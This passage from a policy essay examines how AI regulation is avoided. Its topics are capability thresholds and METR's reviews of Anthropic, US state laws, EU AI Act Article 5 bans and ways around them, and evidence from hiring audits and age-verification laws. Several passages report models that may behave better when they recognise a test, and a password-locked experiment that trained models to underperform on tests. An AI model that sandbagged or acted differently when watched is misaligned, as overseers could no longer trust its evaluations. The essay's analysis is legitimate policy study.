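The sequence fits the idea that a threshold redirects work but doesn't prove it. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, before the company declared the threshold met. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed some training after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm, since it had released Fable 5.2 three weeks before and its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

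### Who does the testing

Developers run most of the tests themselves, and outsiders usually depend on what developers give them. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR (2026) disclosed that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

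METR has nevertheless criticised the company in public. The first version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, published in May 2026, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much damage, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they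 also thought its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

This was a short review of a single document. Anthropic could have vetoed it but cut nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. In November METR had much more access but could publish less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

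Cotra argues that it is too early to talk about auditing while there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than usual, much as cars with defeat devices did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among its limitations.

No public evidence shows a developer adjusting a model or a test to land under a capability threshold. The expectation that some will do so is based on how carmakers behaved in emissions tests. The comparison is imperfect because AI customers pay for ability, so a developer that hides its model's capabilities also hides what it is selling. The shelved OpenAI model also shows that a company's own tests can lead it to withhold a release. The chemical cases suggest a different worry, that developers will guard against the dangers on their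 lists and neglect the rest, as paper makers did when they replaced BPA with BPS. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards are some evidence against this, but they come from only one product at one company.

### What three states require

State laws make parts of these frameworks mandatory for the largest developers, and use compute thresholds to determine which models are covered. California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish a framework explaining their capability thresholds and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require a published framework, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027. From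 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

California lets each company choose its own thresholds, but a developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules make it harder for companies to weaken their commitments quietly, but they also give companies a reason to promise little.

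Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in a separate "frontier compliance framework", which covers less than its scaling policy. The state can enforce this framework, but not the scaling policy that made Anthropic's thresholds well known. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode complained that the framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and summarises a reply in which Amodei defended the arrangement on the grounds that the company needs flexibility. Anthropic says it wants the scaling policy to focus on the most severe dangers, whatever definitions a statute uses. Both motives may have played a part.

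The value of the Illinois audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, because auditors in Gujarat often hid violations by the factories that paid them. METR, by contrast, worked on Mythos 5.1 without pay and has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. Anthropic also bars outside reviewers who have a financial stake in it, or whose income depends entirely on companies like it. But Anthropic picks the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and decides what they may publish about its confidential work, so a reviewer that wants access next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

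Nobody has yet measured whether such reviewers are lenient with AI developers. Rechecks like those in Gujarat could work for a biology threshold, because a second laboratory could repeat the trial with the same model and new volunteers. They would be much harder for the research threshold, which Anthropic declared met based on a forecast. An auditor could check whether the company followed its own procedure in making that forecast, but to judge whether the forecast was right, the auditor would need the confidential figures behind it and would have to make a new forecast.

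## Lists of prohibited AI uses

Prohibited-use lists restrict what people do with an AI model, whereas compute limits and capability thresholds apply to the model itself. The same software can therefore be legal for one use and illegal for another. The most detailed list in law is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

### What Article 5 forbids

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and Article 5 bans the highest. Eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission reads them:

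| Banned use | Limits on the ban |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Must distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Same |
| Social scoring | Must lead to disproportionate treatment, or use data from an unrelated part of life |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
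| Collecting faces for recognition databases | Only untargeted collection from the internet or security cameras |
| Inferring emotions | Only at work or in education, and not for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from the body | Does not cover labelling lawfully acquired data |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Exceptions for certain victims, threats and suspects |

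Each ban applies only when all of its elements are present. The ban on face collection has four. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system, its purpose must be to build or expand a facial recognition database, the collection must be untargeted, and the images must come from the internet or security cameras. A company that removes any one element is outside the ban, so it has a reason to remove whichever is easiest to remove. It could collect voices instead of faces, or use the faces to train a model that draws imaginary people. The second change is safer because a voice can identify its owner, while nobody can be recognised from a picture of an imaginary person.

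The Commission tried to close some of these gaps in advance. If a company collects the faces of one group after another until it has nearly everyone's, the Commission's guidelines treat the whole exercise as untargeted. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also notes in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. Article 5 is therefore a bright-line rule in obvious cases but closer to what Kaplow calls a standard in borderline ones.

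The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, development work before a product reaches the market, or people's purely personal use of AI. The military and national security exemption depends on what a system is used for, so a company that sells the same facial recognition system to the police and an intelligence agency must still comply. The exemption for development work doesn't cover testing on the public, so a city that tries out facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival must follow the Act unless it uses one of the special schemes for such trials. Open-source systems are exempt from many of the Act's duties but not from its bans.

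A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is 7 percent of turnover.

### Emotion recognition at work

If an employer uses software to rate how angry its call-centre staff sound, all the elements of the emotion ban are present. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) lists this among the Commission's examples of banned uses. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the ban doesn't apply if the employer uses the same software to rate only customers. The customer version is legal to sell, but it still counts as high-risk, which brings other duties.

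The engineering is almost the same in the two versions. A customer's anger often partly reflects how the employee handled the call, so a manager who sees customers' emotion scores for each employee may learn much of what the banned version would have shown.

The firm could also sell a tool that detects tiredness, because the guidelines treat fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. It could sell software that counts smiles, as in the Commission's example of a broadcaster that tracks how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. This is lawful as long as the software doesn't conclude that they are happy. Or the firm could use different data, because the ban covers only inferences from *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as voice, face or typing rhythm. The ban therefore applies to software that infers anger from how an employee types, but not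 from the words of the employee's emails.

The guidelines say that a firm can't avoid the ban just by claiming to detect an angry "attitude" instead of anger. A firm could still describe a stress monitor as a safety product, and a regulator would then have to decide whether safety was its real purpose.

Whether these changes make anyone safer depends on why the EU banned the practice. According to the Act's preamble, the science behind emotion recognition is doubtful, its errors can discriminate, and workers and students are in a weak position to object. The fatigue detector answers most of these concerns, since it measures tiredness rather than emotion and can prevent accidents. The customer version still relies on the doubtful science, but customers can at least end the call. Scanning emails for signs of anger is the clearest case of avoidance, because it leaves workers as closely watched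 as before.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

In 2026 the EU added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal for amending the Act didn't include them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, EU governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

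The new bans work differently from the first eight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from selling systems intended for making such material, including "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs. It also bans selling a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A company can therefore make an unlawful image generator lawful by redesigning it, while keeping its other uses.

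The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This standard isn't technology-forcing, because it requires what the best companies already do, but unlike a fixed numerical limit, it becomes stricter as they improve. Companies must also keep correcting misuse that they observe or that others report, even after their safeguards pass a test.

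The new bans cover realistic images of intimate parts or sexual acts, but not cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or partly nude images that show neither. A developer could keep an app's output just outside these definitions and still humiliate the person shown. The bans also apply to users only if they meant to produce the material.

Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority had each already opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images. Since the new bans didn't yet apply, these investigations must rest on other laws. They are better documented than any enforcement of the original eight bans, under which there has been no well-known fine.

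### Ways around the Act

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act can cost up to €400,000 per system and raise development costs by as much as 17 percent. They group the legal ways a firm might avoid these costs according to the part of the Act each one exploits.

A firm might try to keep its system outside the Act's *scope*, which covers machine-based systems with some autonomy. It could have an employee approve each result and argue that the software only gives advice. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer and point out that people tend to rely too heavily on such advice, even when it is wrong. A firm might also put ordinary rule-based software on top of an AI model, or run the model abroad and send only a human's conclusions to Europe.

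Other moves use an *exemption*. A firm could describe commercial work as research, or release a model as open source under terms that give outsiders little of use. The remaining moves put a product in a more lightly regulated *category*. A company might present a tool for schools, which would be high-risk, as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools. It might choose the tests on which its model looks least capable, or train the model to do badly on them. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude to perform at a chosen level on a test when given a password, and compare it to Volkswagen's defeat devices.

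These are hypotheses, because Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act and no court had yet interpreted it. They also note that loopholes sometimes lead to socially useful inventions.

Some ways of evading Article 5 would fail. Changing a product's risk category or releasing it under an open-source licence doesn't help if its use is banned. Outsourcing offers limited protection, because the guidelines treat a company as the user even when contractors run the system on its behalf. Adding a nominal human reviewer is more likely to work, particularly for crime prediction, where the ban exempts software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts. A police force could keep its scoring software and add an officer who nearly always agrees with it. To prove a breach, a regulator would have to show that the officer's judgment made no difference.

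### Hiring software in New York

New York City's law on software that scores or ranks job applicants also depends on how much a human decides. Under the law, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

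*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that its software wasn't covered, or might be breaking the law, and a job applicant can't tell which. The counts therefore don't show how much avoidance or evasion there was.

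A later audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that some of the missing bias audits were breaches of the law. The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. But neither study measured whether hiring software became less biased, which was the purpose of the law. Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, because one that finds bias could help a rejected applicant sue.

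### Where users went after age-verification laws

The best measurements of how people respond to online restrictions come from age-check laws for pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 American states have required these sites to check that visitors are at least 18, for example with an identity document. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in most of those states, while its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, stayed open without checking ages.

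Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of about 550,000 American internet users. They compared people in states where Pornhub had shut down with people in states where it hadn't, before and after each shutdown. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites, this is what happened a month or two later:

| Hours | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
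| 50 | Stayed on sites that never complied |
| 30 | Continued on sites that had restricted access |
| 10 | Moved from complying sites to non-complying ones |
| 10 | Stopped |

Brown and colleagues attribute the 30 hours to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. They couldn't observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time still recorded on blocked sites, though people may have spent some of that time reading the notice about the block. Time on Pornhub alone fell by 54 percent, so a study of only the most famous site would have greatly overstated the effect.

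More importantly, the data omit private browsing and cover only adults, although the laws were meant to protect children. The indirect evidence on children is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that younger people are better at getting around blocks. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without.

Firms that obeyed the laws also lost some visitors to rivals that didn't. Several states had little practical power over foreign companies, but Pornhub complied even though its owner is Canadian. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub, as the best-known site, wanted to lead the industry's legal fight against the laws and avoid another public scandal.

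### Users who can switch to open models

People who want an AI system to do something forbidden have a similar choice. If one company's chatbot refuses, they can try another or download an *open-weight model* (one whose developer has published its weights). Someone who runs such a model on a home computer doesn't need a VPN, because there is no website to block. No authority can recall the copies people already have, and anyone with enough skill can train a copy not to refuse.

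The percentages don't carry over to AI. Moving to another adult website is free and takes seconds, while running a good open model takes a capable computer and some knowledge. Online services that host such models reduce the effort, but the models may also be worse at the task. Half of the hours in the study never moved because the states hardly enforced the law against the sites that ignored it, and the EU can threaten much larger fines.

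The comparison best fits private individuals, such as someone who wants to undress a classmate in a photograph, but it fits companies badly. An employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions has an address, a bank account and staff who can complain, and it remains just as liable under Article 5 if it swaps a commercial model for an open one.

Even a 10 percent fall in prohibited use is worth something if harm rises with the number of people involved, as it probably does with fake nude images. If harm comes from a few determined people, as with biological weapons, the average fall is a poor guide to the benefit, because those people would try hardest to evade the rule. Use bans therefore need to be backed by the rules on access to the most capable models.

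### Company usage policies

AI companies publish usage policies that forbid purposes such as building weapons or making child sexual abuse material. Each company enforces its own policy and can screen requests, refuse them and close accounts, but only while the model runs on computers it controls. A developer that publishes its model's weights can put the same ban in the licence, but it cannot see what users do with the model.

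A company can rewrite its own usage policy, make an exception for a large customer or ignore a breach, which it can't do with a law. The people harmed are usually not parties to the contract. In Europe, the policy also doesn't shift legal responsibility. If a seller's terms forbid emotion recognition at work and an employer does it anyway, the employer is still subject to the legal ban under the European Commission's guidelines. Under the 2026 amendment, usage restrictions are among the safeguards that may help keep an image generator legal, which gives companies a stronger reason to enforce them.

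The EU's AI Act does not cover military use, so a company's own terms may be the only list of prohibited uses that applies there. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

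Within days, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. It accepted the wording about lawful purposes and said that its contract contained similar limits. The department was therefore able to turn quickly to another supplier. Anthropic kept to its list at considerable cost, which is evidence that a company can keep its written commitments. The dispute doesn't show that the list prevented any particular use, because outsiders can't see what the department does with the models it has.

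### Did a use ban lead to a safer design?

There is little evidence that any of these lists has produced a safer product. The New York law required audits, and researchers counted those but not improvements in the software. The age-verification laws led some sites to build age checks, as the states wanted, but the largest site mostly withdrew. It uses an outside age-checking service in Louisiana, so a lawful design was available. Brown and colleagues discuss another design, in which a phone stores its owner's age and passes it to each site. This could stop people from using VPNs to avoid the checks, but it would not work on sites that ignore the law. Anthropic's screening for weapons work is a safety feature, but the company built it mainly in connection with a capability threshold.

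The nudification ban has the best chance of changing that because it rewards safeguards directly. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the measures that would let a system stay on the market. Researchers could test the effect by running the same lawful prompts, agreed with the authorities, on the same image generators in Europe and elsewhere, before and after 2 December. The European Union exempts compliance tests from the ban on child abuse material where national law allows them, which could permit such work.

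The comparison would still be difficult. Companies knew about the ban from July, and some were already under investigation, so they may have added safeguards well before it took effect. If a company installed the same filter worldwide, its product would also improve outside Europe. Researchers would then have no unaffected group, and comparing Europe with other regions would understate the ban's effect.
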